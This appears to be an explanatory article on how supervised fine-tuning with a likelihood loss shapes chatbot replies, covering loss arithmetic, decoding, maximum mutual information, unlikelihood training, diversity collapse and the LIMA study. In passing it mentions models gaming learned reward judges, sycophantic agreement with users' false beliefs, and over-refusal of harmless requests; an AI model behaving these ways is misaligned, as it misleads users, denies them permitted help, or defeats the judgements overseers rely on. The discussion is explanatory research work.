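# Limits of likelihood-based supervised fine-tuning for conversational quality in chatbots

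## How a chatbot is trained on human replies

A chatbot is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language. Most chatbots today run on a large language model, a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Developers first train the network to predict a vast amount of general text. The resulting base model has learned grammar and a great deal of knowledge, but it continues text and does not reliably answer the user. The usual next step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect conversations with example replies, called demonstrations, and train the model further to increase the likelihood of each reply, which is its probability given the conversation before it.

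Researchers disagree about how well a chatbot can learn to converse by training on human replies. Some argue that likelihood is the wrong quantity to maximise, since a probable reply need not be a good one. Others think maximising likelihood works well as long as the human replies are good. Still others think a model must also learn from judgements of its own replies.

### The loss on one reply

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Let x stand for the conversation so far and y for the human reply, with tokens y₁ to yₘ. The model gives each token a probability that depends on x and on the tokens before it. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole reply, and the SFT loss is minus the logarithm of that product:

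loss(x, y) = −log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₂ | x, y₁) − … − log p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

Suppose somebody types "Are you free tonight?" and the reply in the dataset is "I am busy", which is three tokens. The model gives "I" a probability of 0.5, then "am" 0.2, then "busy" 0.1, so the whole reply has a probability of 0.01. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.693 + 1.609 + 2.303, or 4.61.

Longer replies tend to have larger total losses because they contain more tokens, so researchers usually report perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. Here the average loss is 1.535 and the perplexity is 4.64, which roughly matches the uncertainty of choosing among 4.64 equally likely tokens at each step. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that predicted every token correctly with certainty would have a perplexity of 1.

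Training adjusts the model's parameters so that these probabilities rise and those of other tokens fall. The change in loss for a token depends only on the ratio of its new probability to its old one. Doubling the probability of "busy" from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the loss by 0.69, as does raising that of "I" from 0.5 to 1. A token that a person wrote therefore adds a lot to the loss if the model gave it a probability near zero. The loss does not measure whether the reply was true, kind or useful.

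The loss normally covers only the assistant's side of the conversation. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an open training recipe from Amazon, had 44.5 billion tokens of example conversations. Masking the users' turns, the system messages and the output of software tools left 27.0 billion tokens that counted towards the loss.

During training, the model always continues the human's text. When it predicts "busy", the preceding words are the human's "I am", even if the model would have begun with "Yes". In use, however, there is no human reply, so the model continues its own output. *A Neural Conversational Model* (Vinyals and Le, 2015) described this arrangement for one of the first neural chatbots, and SFT still works the same way. One odd token can create a context that no demonstration covered, and errors can compound from there, as Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point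 out in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*.

### Decoding

The trained model outputs probabilities, and a separate rule, the decoding method, turns them into a reply. Greedy decoding picks the most likely token at every step. Beam search keeps several partial replies as it goes and returns the one with the highest total probability. Vinyals and Le described both. Current chatbots mostly sample, drawing each token at random according to its probability.

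Two settings control the sampling. Temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities. At 1.0 they stay as the model produced them, and near zero sampling turns into greedy decoding. Top-p keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to p. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence evaluated most of the models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of six open language models, at a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95. These settings are close to sampling from the model's original probabilities, but they exclude the least likely tokens.

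The training objective is harder to judge from a chatbot's replies because they also depend on decoding, the method used to choose a reply from the model's probabilities. Suppose 40% of people would answer a message with some version of "I don't know" and the rest would each say something different. A model that has learned this perfectly will still give the generic reply every time if the decoding method picks the most likely reply.

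### What the best possible model would do

The loss on one reply says little about where training is heading. For that one needs the average over all the replies that people might give. Let h(y | x) be the share of people who would answer x with y. For any reply,

−log p(y | x) = −log h(y | x) + log [h(y | x) / p(y | x)]

Averaging both sides over human replies gives

average loss = entropy of human replies + forward KL divergence from human replies to the model's

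The entropy measures how unpredictable people's replies are. Training cannot lower it, because it does not depend on the model. The forward Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures the mismatch between the probabilities of people's replies and those the model assigns. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the model gives every reply the same probability as people do. As Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) state in the mathematical tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, minimising the SFT loss therefore has the same solutions as minimising the forward KL divergence.

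An invented case makes this concrete. A user writes that their dog died this morning. Of the people in the dataset, 70% send a kind reply and 30% a dismissive one, and for simplicity everyone in each group uses the same words. Here are the average losses of three models:

| Probability of the kind reply | Probability of the dismissive reply | Entropy | Forward KL | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
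| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0 | 0.61 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 1.39 |

The model with the lowest loss is dismissive to three in ten grieving users, because three in ten of the sampled replies were dismissive. A kinder model would have a higher loss, and one that gave dismissive replies zero probability would have an infinite loss. At best, likelihood training therefore produces a model that replies as the people in the sample do, including their bad replies. Developers who want something better have to change the sample or the objective.

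One alternative objective is reverse KL, which swaps the two distributions in the divergence. Reverse KL is large when the model produces replies that people rarely give, but it penalises the model only lightly for leaving out replies that people do give. In the example, the model that is always kind has a reverse KL of only 0.36. Zeng and colleagues describe forward KL as covering all the modes of human behaviour and reverse KL as seeking out some of them, which can be preferable when only part of the behaviour is worth copying. Reverse KL requires fresh replies from the model during training.

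Real training does not reach the ideal either. Datasets are finite, and Zeng and colleagues note that nobody can minimise the loss exactly for a neural network. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned on comments that people had written on students' essays. The model's comments contained a question 41.5% of the time, compared with 27% for the human comments. A perfect copy would have stayed near 27%. The model also used a smaller, more repetitive vocabulary than the human commenters. The dataset was small and decoding may have played a part, so the gap cannot be attributed to the training objective alone. It does show that a fine-tuned model can exaggerate a habit of the people whose writing it was trained on.

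### The order of training

Pretraining comes first and uses the same loss, on general text instead of replies. Zeng and colleagues give the example of Meta's Llama 3, which was pretrained on more than 15 trillion tokens. SFT comes next and uses far less data. According to the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), it teaches the model to follow instructions, format its answers and use the chat template, the hidden markers that separate one speaker's turn from the next. Chang and colleagues used about nine million examples and went through them three times. They credit SFT with building broad abilities that later stages only refine, and reject the common description of it as a warm-up.

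After SFT, developers usually train the model on judgements of replies. Preference optimisation uses pairs of replies to the same message, one better and one worse. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a student who has to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The better reply suggests apologising politely and offering a new date. The worse one says "Just say you were busy" and adds that professors have to deal with it. SFT would show the model only the better reply. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the best-known preference method, raises the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one. It compares both probabilities with those from a frozen copy of the model, to keep the model from drifting too far from that copy. The model learns from a fixed set of pairs and generates no replies during training.

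Reinforcement learning (RL) scores replies that the model writes itself and makes the high-scoring ones more probable. For chat, the scores often come from a reward model, a second network trained on human choices between pairs of replies. It gives each reply a number, and the difference between two numbers predicts which reply a judge will choose. A reply with a one-point lead should be preferred about 73% of the time. The usual objective also subtracts a penalty for moving away from the SFT model. OpenAI made this method famous with InstructGPT in 2022, and it takes more computing than SFT. For the largest InstructGPT models, SFT took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and the RL stage took 60, according to *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers. These figures leave out other work, such as training the reward model.

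A program can score answers that can be definitively checked, as in mathematics or code. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) separates the methods by what they teach: SFT teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste using a learned judge, and RL with checkable rewards teaches judgement using a program. No such program exists for checking whether a reply is comforting, so training for conversation depends mostly on the learned judge, which is easier to exploit than a program.

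That weakness affects the order of the stages. Chang and colleagues run SFT first and then seven further stages, leaving RL on general chat quality until last because its judge is the easiest for a model to game. The K2 Team reversed the usual order for its largest model. It applied RL to five separate copies, merged them, and only then used SFT to close gaps found in testing. Two of its mid-sized models had SFT and no RL. The Solar Open team put successful outputs from early RL runs back into the SFT data, so a demonstration may be a reply that RL selected. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In its safety overview of the model, it attributes gains in alignment, which it defines as behaviour that matches what people intend, to changes at every point from the pretraining data to the grading during RL. Because developers combine the stages in such different ways, comparing two finished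 chatbots cannot isolate what SFT contributed, which requires an experiment that changes one stage and holds the others fixed.

### Who writes the demonstrations

Before 2015, most conversational systems used hand-written rules or long pipelines of components for narrow tasks such as booking a flight. That year, several groups trained neural networks on recorded conversations to produce replies directly. *The Rapidly Changing Landscape of Conversational Agents* (2018) credits Vinyals and Le with the first such end-to-end model, though they cite slightly earlier work on Twitter-style exchanges.

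Vinyals and Le had no separate pretraining stage. They trained one network on 30 million tokens of chats from a computer helpdesk and another on 62 million sentences of film subtitles. The helpdesk model reached a perplexity of 8, against 18 for an older method that counts short word sequences. The film model reached 17, against 28 for the older method. We cannot conclude from this that the helpdesk network was the better model, because helpdesk staff are more predictable than film characters and the entropy term is lower for them. In the published sample conversations, the helpdesk model talked a user through a network connection problem, while the film model gave its job as lawyer in one answer and doctor in the next. Vinyals and Le already had doubts about the method, and wrote that the model conversed well "despite optimizing the wrong objective function". They argued that people talk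 to exchange information over a longer stretch, whereas the network learned only to predict the next step. Others soon noticed that such models gave short, generic replies, as *Generating High-Quality and Informative Conversation Responses with Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2017) records.

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired labellers to write demonstrations instead of using existing conversations. This changed h in the formula above from whatever people say to what paid writers say under instructions.

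In 2026, other models write much of the training data. Jiang and colleagues surveyed applications from 2023 to 2025 and found a shift away from data obtained through the paid interfaces of commercial models and towards data from models with freely available weights. Chang and colleagues took all their SFT data from 17 public datasets, several of which contain the output of models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) uses 200,000 training conversations, half of which are synthetic dialogues from NVIDIA. The K2 Team generated its SFT data mainly with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3. For most of the training run, the team used every example without checking whether it was correct, then repeated the correct ones at the end.

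The largest companies disclose less. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists synthetic data from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and specialised models, including examples for instruction following and safety. It also lists data created by vendors and experienced professionals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is briefer and mentions public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. Both documents describe training as a whole, so the share of demonstrations written by humans remains unknown.

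When a model writes the demonstrations, SFT can at best produce a copy of that model. The original model's habits usually come partly from preference optimisation or RL, so human judgements reach the new model indirectly, through imitation. SFT's success on such data therefore shows less about imitating people than it might seem.

### What counts as good conversation

Conversational quality is a loose term that covers several qualities, and a reply can have one without the others. A helpful reply gives the user correct information that fits their situation and brings them closer to their goal. Agreeing with a user's false belief may please them but still leave them worse off, a fault researchers call sycophancy.

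Empathy has three parts. Suppose a user writes, "Failed my driving test for the fourth time. Dad picks me up in ten minutes." Understanding the feeling means recognising that the user is disappointed and probably also dreads the conversation in the car. Sharing the feeling means being moved by it, as a friend might be. A chatbot can produce words that express this, but raters can't tell from a transcript whether it feels anything. Acting on the feeling means adjusting the help to suit it, for instance by working out what to say to Dad first and leaving the plan for a fifth test until tomorrow.

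A safe reply does not help anyone cause serious harm and does not harm the user, for example by encouraging a delusion or a plan for self-harm. A chatbot could meet this standard by refusing everything, so good safety tests also count refusals of harmless requests.

Conversational quality is hard to measure because a message has many acceptable replies. A match with one reference answer proves little, and perplexity only measures how well the model predicted the recorded replies. People can instead rate replies directly, either on a scale or against a checklist. Scores can depend heavily on how strict the measure is. In *Toward Anthropomorphic Dialogue* (2026), a study of human-like chat, a 27-billion-parameter model scored 88.09% on accuracy by turn but only 39.00% on a strict measure that required it to pass every item. In the same study, a smaller model had the best average scores for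 naturalness, concision and rhythm, but was much weaker at keeping to the context of the whole conversation.

In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two replies and picks one, which avoids the problem of deciding what "7 out of 10" means. The result is a win rate, which depends on the opponent and the prompts. In one benchmark, the model of Chang and colleagues, just before its final stage, won 83.1% of comparisons on hard prompts and 38.6% on creative writing.

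Human judges are slow and expensive, so a language model, called an LLM judge, often replaces them. It scores replies according to the values in its instructions. For example, the K2 Team used a judge in training that gave 1 point for a correct factual answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.25 for declining to answer when an answer existed. Under that rule, a model scores best on such questions by guessing whenever its chance of being right is above 25%. A person with a medical question might want a more cautious rule.

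Ratings of single replies also don't measure what happens over a long exchange. To test long exchanges cheaply, researchers use simulated users, which are language models that play the human side, answer the chatbot's questions and supply details as the conversation goes on. The K2 Team also used such conversations for training. A simulated user can show whether a chatbot asks for the missing order number. But its report of feeling comforted is only generated text, and doesn't show that a person having a bad day would feel comforted.

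## The case that likelihood is the wrong objective

Vinyals and Le had doubts about the likelihood objective even as they used it. The same year, in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) called it "unsuited to response generation tasks". The network they had trained on film subtitles gave fluent replies with almost no content. For the input "How old are you?", the top-ranked reply was "I don't know". "Twenty-five" was among the candidates, but it ranked below "I'm fine". Four stock sentences, including "I don't know what you are talking about" and "Oh my god", made up 32% of the replies.

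Only 0.45% of the lines in the film dialogue used for training contained "I don't know". Something in the training or in the way replies were chosen made such stock sentences far more common in the chatbot's replies than in the data.

### Why generic replies win

*Neural Conversation Models and How to Rein Them in* (Galetzka, Beyer and Schlangen, 2023), a survey of research up to 2022, defines a generic reply as one that fits many conversations equally well. It treats such a reply as a breach of the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim that a contribution should be as informative as the conversation requires.

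Suppose someone writes, "How was Lisbon?" Of the people who might answer, 5% say exactly "Good, thanks." The other 95% mention the trams, the food or a lost suitcase in thousands of different ways, and no single wording has a probability above 0.1%. Specific replies are 19 times as common as the generic one. But beam search looks for one likely string and does not add up the probabilities of all the specific replies. It picks "Good, thanks" because that reply is at least 50 times as likely as any other.

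A weak model's most likely reply can be generic even when every message has one obvious answer. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) proves a result of this kind for steps of reasoning, and the same arithmetic works for replies. Suppose there are 20 equally common messages. For each one, 90% of people give the reply that fits, which is different for every message, and 10% say "I don't know". A model that can tell the messages apart gives the fitting reply a probability of 0.9. A model that cannot tell them apart reaches its lowest loss by giving "I don't know" a probability of 0.1 and each of the 20 fitting replies 0.9/20, or 0.045. "I don't know" is then its most likely reply to all 20 messages. With n messages that the model cannot tell apart, the generic reply is the most likely one when n is greater than 0.9/0.1, or 9.

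The early networks behaved much like this. Li, Galley and colleagues saw them give reasonable replies to simple messages such as "How are you doing?" and more stock replies as the messages became more complex.

### Maximum mutual information

Their remedy was to prefer replies that depend on the message. They called the criterion maximum mutual information (MMI), and it scores each candidate reply y to a message x as follows:

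score(y) = log p(y | x) − λ log p(y)

The first term is the usual log-likelihood. In the second, p(y) is the probability of the reply when the model sees no message, so the term penalises replies that are likely whatever the message. λ sets the size of the penalty. At λ = 0 the score is ordinary likelihood, and at λ = 1 it is the mutual information between this message and this reply.

Here are two replies to the question about Lisbon, with λ at 0.5:

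| Reply | Probability given the message | Probability overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Good, thanks" | 0.05 | 0.04 | −3.00 + 1.61 = −1.39 |
| "We got lost on the trams" | 0.001 | 0.00001 | −6.91 + 5.76 = −1.15 |

The specific reply scores higher, although it is 50 times less likely than the generic one. The question about Lisbon makes the sentence about trams 100 times as probable as it is in general, but makes "Good, thanks" only 1.25 times as probable. If λ were below about 0.47, the generic reply would score higher.

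The penalty also favors strings that are rare because they are bad. A garbled sentence with a probability of 0.0001 given the message and 0.00000001 overall would score 0 and beat both replies. Li, Galley and colleagues encountered this kind of ungrammatical output and developed two workarounds. One applies the penalty only to the first words of a reply, which largely determine the rest. The other uses ordinary likelihood to generate a long list of candidates, then reranks them by also scoring how well each reply predicts the message. This lowers the rank of "I don't know", which could follow almost any message and so doesn't predict any particular one well.

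On 23 million Twitter exchanges, the reranking version raised the BLEU score, which measures word overlap with human replies, from 4.31 to 5.22. Distinct word pairs rose from 10.7% to 27.0% of all words generated. On film dialogue, penalising the first words worked better, raising BLEU from 1.28 to 1.74 and distinct pairs from 1.4% to 6.6%. Five judges compared replies to each of 1,000 Twitter messages. They preferred the reranked replies to the baseline's by an average of 0.11, where 0 means no preference, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.14.

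That margin is small, and the study's design favoured the reranked replies. The researchers told the judges to prefer specific replies and chose test conversations partly for being interesting. Variety alone did not win over the judges, since an older system based on machine translation produced even more varied word pairs (35.1%) but lost to the reranked replies by a wider margin than the baseline did.

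These results are good evidence against picking the likeliest reply but much weaker evidence against likelihood training, because Li, Galley and colleagues never trained a network to maximise mutual information. They trained with likelihood and applied the new score only when choosing a reply. They explained that training with the score was difficult and that they wanted to adjust λ without retraining. The likelihood-trained network could therefore already generate the better replies, and the new score only helped select them.

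### Learning what not to say

A second complaint is that SFT training gives the model no examples of what to avoid, and its loss doesn't depend on how the model divides probability among replies other than the recorded one. Suppose a user writes "I failed my exam" and the model gives the recorded reply, "Oh no, what happened?", a probability of 0.9. The loss is 0.105 whether the remaining 0.1 goes to "Oh no, which exam?" or to an insult.

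Training lowers the probabilities of alternatives to the target token, but it pushes against each one in proportion to the probability it already has, regardless of its meaning. A cruel word and a misspelt one, each with a probability of 0.001, receive the same small push. People who care much more about one mistake than the other cannot express this in the loss, which matters for rare harmful replies.

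Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), a group that included Jason Weston of Facebook AI Research, proposed a direct remedy in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*. They added a term for tokens that the model should avoid:

loss = −log p(wanted token) − α log(1 − p(unwanted token))

The new term grows with the probability of the unwanted token, from 0.01 at a probability of 0.01 to 0.69 at 0.5 and 4.61 at 0.99. The coefficient α sets the term's weight relative to the ordinary loss. Developers can choose which tokens to penalize based on the fault they want to remove.

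The first target was repetition. Welleck and colleagues trained a language model on Wikipedia articles and had it continue passages with greedy decoding. One continuation began with a list of languages and ended by repeating "Portuguese" dozens of times. On average, 44.2% of the four-word sequences in a continuation were repeats, compared with 0.6% in human text. Penalising words that had already appeared in the passage cut this to 28.3%. The researchers then penalised repeated sequences in the model's own continuations, which lowered the rate to 5.8% after 1,500 updates.

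Perplexity barely changed, rising from 25.64 to 26.72, but crowdworkers preferred the new model's text to the baseline's in 82% of comparisons when both used beam search. Two models can thus predict human text about equally well and still write very differently, which is the paper's best argument for its claim that "the likelihood objective itself is at fault".

Weston's group next applied the method to chatbots. Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That!*, started from a network trained on 2.2 billion Reddit comments and fine-tuned it with a different penalty for each of four faults. These are their results on three sets of conversations and questions:

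| Fault | Measure | People | Likelihood only | With unlikelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Word sequences copied from the conversation | 2.2% | 11.3% | 3.3% |
| Repetition | Repeated word sequences within a long answer | 1.0% | 61.7% | 5.5% |
| Overused words | Share of the text made up of the commonest words | 40.0% | 49.1% | 43.0% |
| Contradiction | Neutral sentence rated likelier than a contradictory one | not measured | 18% | 78% |

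The contradiction test measured which of two given sentences the model rated higher, so random guessing would have scored 50%. In one example, a speaker says that they love watching baseball but do not like running. The likelihood-trained model gave "I love running" a higher probability than "I despise running". Li, Roller and colleagues suspected that contradictions get higher probabilities because they share many words with the sentence they contradict. After training on labelled contradictions, the model's perplexity on "I love running" rose from 25.5 to 226.9, while on "I despise running" it fell from 29.9 to 9.4. In full dialogues, accuracy improved less, from 36.8% to 69.8%. A model could also pass this test and still contradict itself in its own replies.

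Each penalty mainly fixed the fault it was designed for. Penalising repetition within a reply only reduced copying from 11.3% to 9.8%. Reducing the use of the most common words to the human level required a heavy penalty, which raised perplexity from 11.4 to 14.4. Someone must also identify each fault in advance and find examples of it, which is easy for repeated phrases but hard for a condescending tone.

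Unlikelihood training keeps the likelihood term, but its inventors argued that imitation needs a supplement. Their most effective version penalised text that the model itself had written. Jiwei Li, lead author on the MMI paper, moved in a similar direction. Li's Stanford dissertation, *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), also objects that training on single turns ignores the long-term success of a conversation, and it uses RL to address this.

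### The case for blaming decoding

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) attributed the same repetitive text to the way researchers were choosing words. They generated text with OpenAI's GPT-2 Large, varying only the decoding method. The table gives the share of 5,000 generated passages that ended in a repeating loop, and GPT-2's perplexity on each kind of text.

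| Source of the text | Ended in a loop | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 1.50 |
| Beam search, 16 partial texts | 28.94% | 1.48 |
| Sampling from all tokens | 0.22% | 22.73 |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 0.36% | 13.13 |
| People | 0.28% | 12.38 |

Greedy decoding and beam search produced text that was far more predictable than human writing. This is unsurprising, because the most likely sequence can be very atypical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but nobody would expect to see it. Holtzman and colleagues, drawing on Grice, suggest that people's words are regularly less predictable than they could be because people avoid stating the obvious. Decoding can also get stuck in loops, because each repetition of a phrase raises the probability the model assigns to repeating it again.

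Sampling from all the tokens solved the repetition but produced nonsense, including an invented animal called an "umidauda". The vocabulary contains tens of thousands of improbable tokens, which together come up often enough to derail a passage. Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced and most people now call top-p, removes them. The remaining set may hold one or two tokens when the model gives those most of the probability, or a thousand when many words would fit. The resulting text was close to human text in both columns of the table.

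In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) later explained why such methods work. They proved that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining token could really occur. Their explanation assumes that the model's probabilities contain errors, and training may still be partly responsible for them. Forward KL is one likely source of this low-probability tail, since it penalises a model only mildly for spreading a little probability over things people never say.

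Supporters of a new objective gave several reasons not to rely on sampling. Li, Galley and colleagues had already dismissed it in a footnote, arguing that it was better to find a proper objective than to add noise to an inadequate one. *Straight to the Gradient* (2021) found that sampling produced poor text in tasks where the input largely determines the output, such as summarising, and chatbots get many such requests. Holtzman and colleagues themselves doubted that larger models trained to predict one word at a time would escape the "lowest common denominator".

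Direct comparisons slightly favoured unlikelihood training. Crowdworkers preferred unlikelihood training with beam search to nucleus sampling in 59% of comparisons, but Welleck and colleagues could not rule out chance. Language researchers, who made fewer judgements, preferred it in 83%, a statistically significant result. For chat, Li, Roller and colleagues matched the two methods on their use of common words and found that replies from unlikelihood training shared more words with the recorded human reply, scoring 0.190 against 0.160. Word overlap is a poor measure of quality when a message has many good answers.

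The decoding argument is stronger for stock replies and loops. Changing the sampling rule removed nearly all of GPT-2's loops without retraining, and MMI made replies less dull without changing the training objective. The argument is weaker for contradictions, because if a model gives "I love running" a higher probability than "I despise running", sampling will reproduce the contradiction. But the objective may not be at fault here. A model that matched human probabilities exactly would contradict itself only as often as people do, so the 18% may reflect a small network that had learned its data badly. Harmful replies are the clearest case against the objective itself, because a model that reproduced its data perfectly would produce them too.

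### The same faults in large models

Most chatbots now sample their replies, and models are far better at distinguishing one message from another than they were in these experiments, so both mechanisms that favoured "I don't know" have weakened. The absence of bad examples in SFT also matters less now that DPO or a similar method often follows it.

Pipis and colleagues found little looping in several instruction-tuned models, and they cite earlier work that attributes the decline to better training data and larger scale. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, loop more often. The researchers gave open models competition mathematics problems and counted a response as looping if any sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter model looped in 30% of its responses, compared with 4% for the 32-billion-parameter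 model whose outputs it had learned to imitate.

This gap is informative because a perfect copy would loop no more than the original. Raising the temperature removed most of the loops, but the smaller model still wrote much longer responses than its teacher, so Pipis and colleagues call temperature a stopgap. They attribute the loops to errors in learning, such as the hedging described above, where the easy step of restating a fact keeps its probability while the hard next step loses probability to similar-looking alternatives. This explanation supports the old complaint about poor probabilities, though it suggests that the problem is imperfect imitation rather than imitation as a goal.

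Current chatbots are dull in a different way from earlier ones. They usually say something specific about the message, but they may say nearly the same thing every time. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models each answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times. They scored how similar the responses were in meaning, with 1 meaning identical. For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the average similarity was above 0.8, even though the temperature was 1.0. Two models from the same company produced an identical motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

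Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the study has no human baseline. Nobody has made that comparison, so it is unclear how alarming the result is. People who answer the same request also share a topic and much of their vocabulary. When Schaeffer and colleagues took pairs of responses that expressed different ideas, between 20% and 32% still scored above 0.8 for similarity. Responses in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. Schaeffer and colleagues also found excess similarity in their own test, where 80.5% of 750 metaphors for time from 15 models compared time to a river.

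Jiang, Chai and colleagues tried min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety, but 61.2% of response pairs still scored above 0.8 for similarity. They concluded that training should be part of the solution. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that min-p may not increase variety, and they show that changing the prompt does.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, located the loss of variety more precisely. They used Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. For 15 tasks, the researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much they differed in meaning. The figures below are changes in percentage points, counting the base model's variety as 100%:

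| Stage | Model trained to reason first | Model trained to answer directly |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | −62 | −38 |
| DPO | −4 | −23 |
| RL | +4 | −5 |
| Variety remaining | 38% | 34% |

The examples behind the SFT row were narrow, so the row is weaker evidence against likelihood training than it first appears. Likelihood training is supposed to preserve the full range of its examples, but the reasoning model learned from the output of only two other models, while the direct model's data came from a wider set of sources. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the data. The comparison is imperfect because the direct model started from the reasoning model's SFT version and then regained some of the lost variety. Models that went straight from pretraining to RL kept 93% of their variety, but their stories were no better than the base model's.

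In story writing, the lack of diversity has shifted since 2015 from wording to meaning. After full training, the reasoning model's stories scored 0.80 for variety in wording, against 0.23 for the base model's, but their variety in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Li, Galley and colleagues measured diversity by counting distinct words and word pairs, which can miss such a change or even register it as progress. An LLM judge also preferred the new stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. A user who reads one story gets a better story, and the loss of variety appears only across many users or requests.

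Karouzos and colleagues conclude that methods applied after training cannot fully restore the lost variety. Their main test, switching off the model's reasoning, left variety unchanged in most tasks. They did not test prompts that ask for something different, so their finding is compatible with that of Schaeffer and colleagues. Training sets a narrow default, but users who know to ask can get somewhat more variety. On questions about values, the reasoning model's answers had become much more alike in wording and topic, yet they still tended to contradict one another. The researchers could not tell whether this reflected a real range of views or incoherence.

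Replacing likelihood with a reward does not remove the risk of stock phrases. In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI reported that its models, starting with GPT-5.1, had begun filling their metaphors with goblins and gremlins. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, this happened because a reward signal used to train a "Nerdy" personality happened to favour creature metaphors. That personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, and the habit then spread to other modes through a feedback loop in training. OpenAI withdrew the personality and removed the reward.

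Stock reassurance is another example. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT's New Update Will 'Reduce the Cringe' Factor* reported that users of GPT-5.2 Instant complained about lines such as "First of all — you're not broken", and that some cancelled their subscriptions. People who only wanted information felt that the chatbot was treating them as if they were panicking. OpenAI promised that the next version would cut phrases like "Stop. Take a breath.", according to 9to5Mac. It is unclear whether RL, the demonstrations or both produced these lines, but RLVER, an experiment that used RL to train for empathy, also produced stock reassurances. A comforting sentence that suits almost any unhappy message can repeatedly earn a good score, much as "I don't know" once earned a high likelihood.

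## The case that good examples are enough

If likelihood training copies the people in its data, an obvious remedy is to use examples from people who converse better. Many researchers accept the objective and blame poor chatbots on careless examples or on base models with too little knowledge. The dull neural chatbots of the 2010s had both problems, since their developers trained small models on whatever people had typed on Twitter and Reddit.

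*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Meta, proposed the best-known version of this view, the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment, the training that turns a base model into an assistant, only teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". The pretraining text includes forum quarrels, film scripts and patient answers to strangers' questions, and a base model can continue any of them. Fine-tuning makes it stick to the patient answers, and if that is all fine-tuning has to do, a few examples should be enough.

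### A thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA, a base model with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 pairs of prompts and replies. They used the ordinary SFT loss, without RL or preference data. They took 400 examples from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from a collection of language tasks. They wrote the other 200 themselves.

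The LIMA training set was meant to combine varied prompts with replies in a single style. From Stack Exchange, it included only top answers with a score of at least 10, and excluded any that were very short, very long, written in the first person or dependent on other answers. The researchers' own replies usually acknowledged the question before answering it.

Crowdworkers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with commercial chatbots on 300 test prompts. LIMA's reply won or tied in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Anthropic's Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RL on human preferences. The crowdworkers preferred GPT-4's reply in the other 57% of its comparisons.

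The commercial models had different base models from LIMA, so these comparisons cannot separate the effect of the examples from that of pretraining. The comparison with Alpaca avoids this problem because Zhou and colleagues trained the same 65-billion-parameter base model on Alpaca's 52,000 machine-generated examples. The crowdworkers tended to prefer LIMA's replies, which is the study's cleanest evidence that carefully prepared examples can beat a much larger number of ordinary ones. However, the test prompts may have favoured LIMA. Members of the research team wrote 230 of them, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the people writing test prompts had been in contact with those writing training prompts.

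Each of LIMA's 1,000 training examples had only one turn. In ten live conversations, the model often referred back to earlier messages, but in six of them it failed to follow a request within the first three exchanges. The researchers then added 30 longer dialogues, ten of their own and 20 adapted from Stack Exchange comment threads, and repeated the fine-tuning from the start. The share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46.

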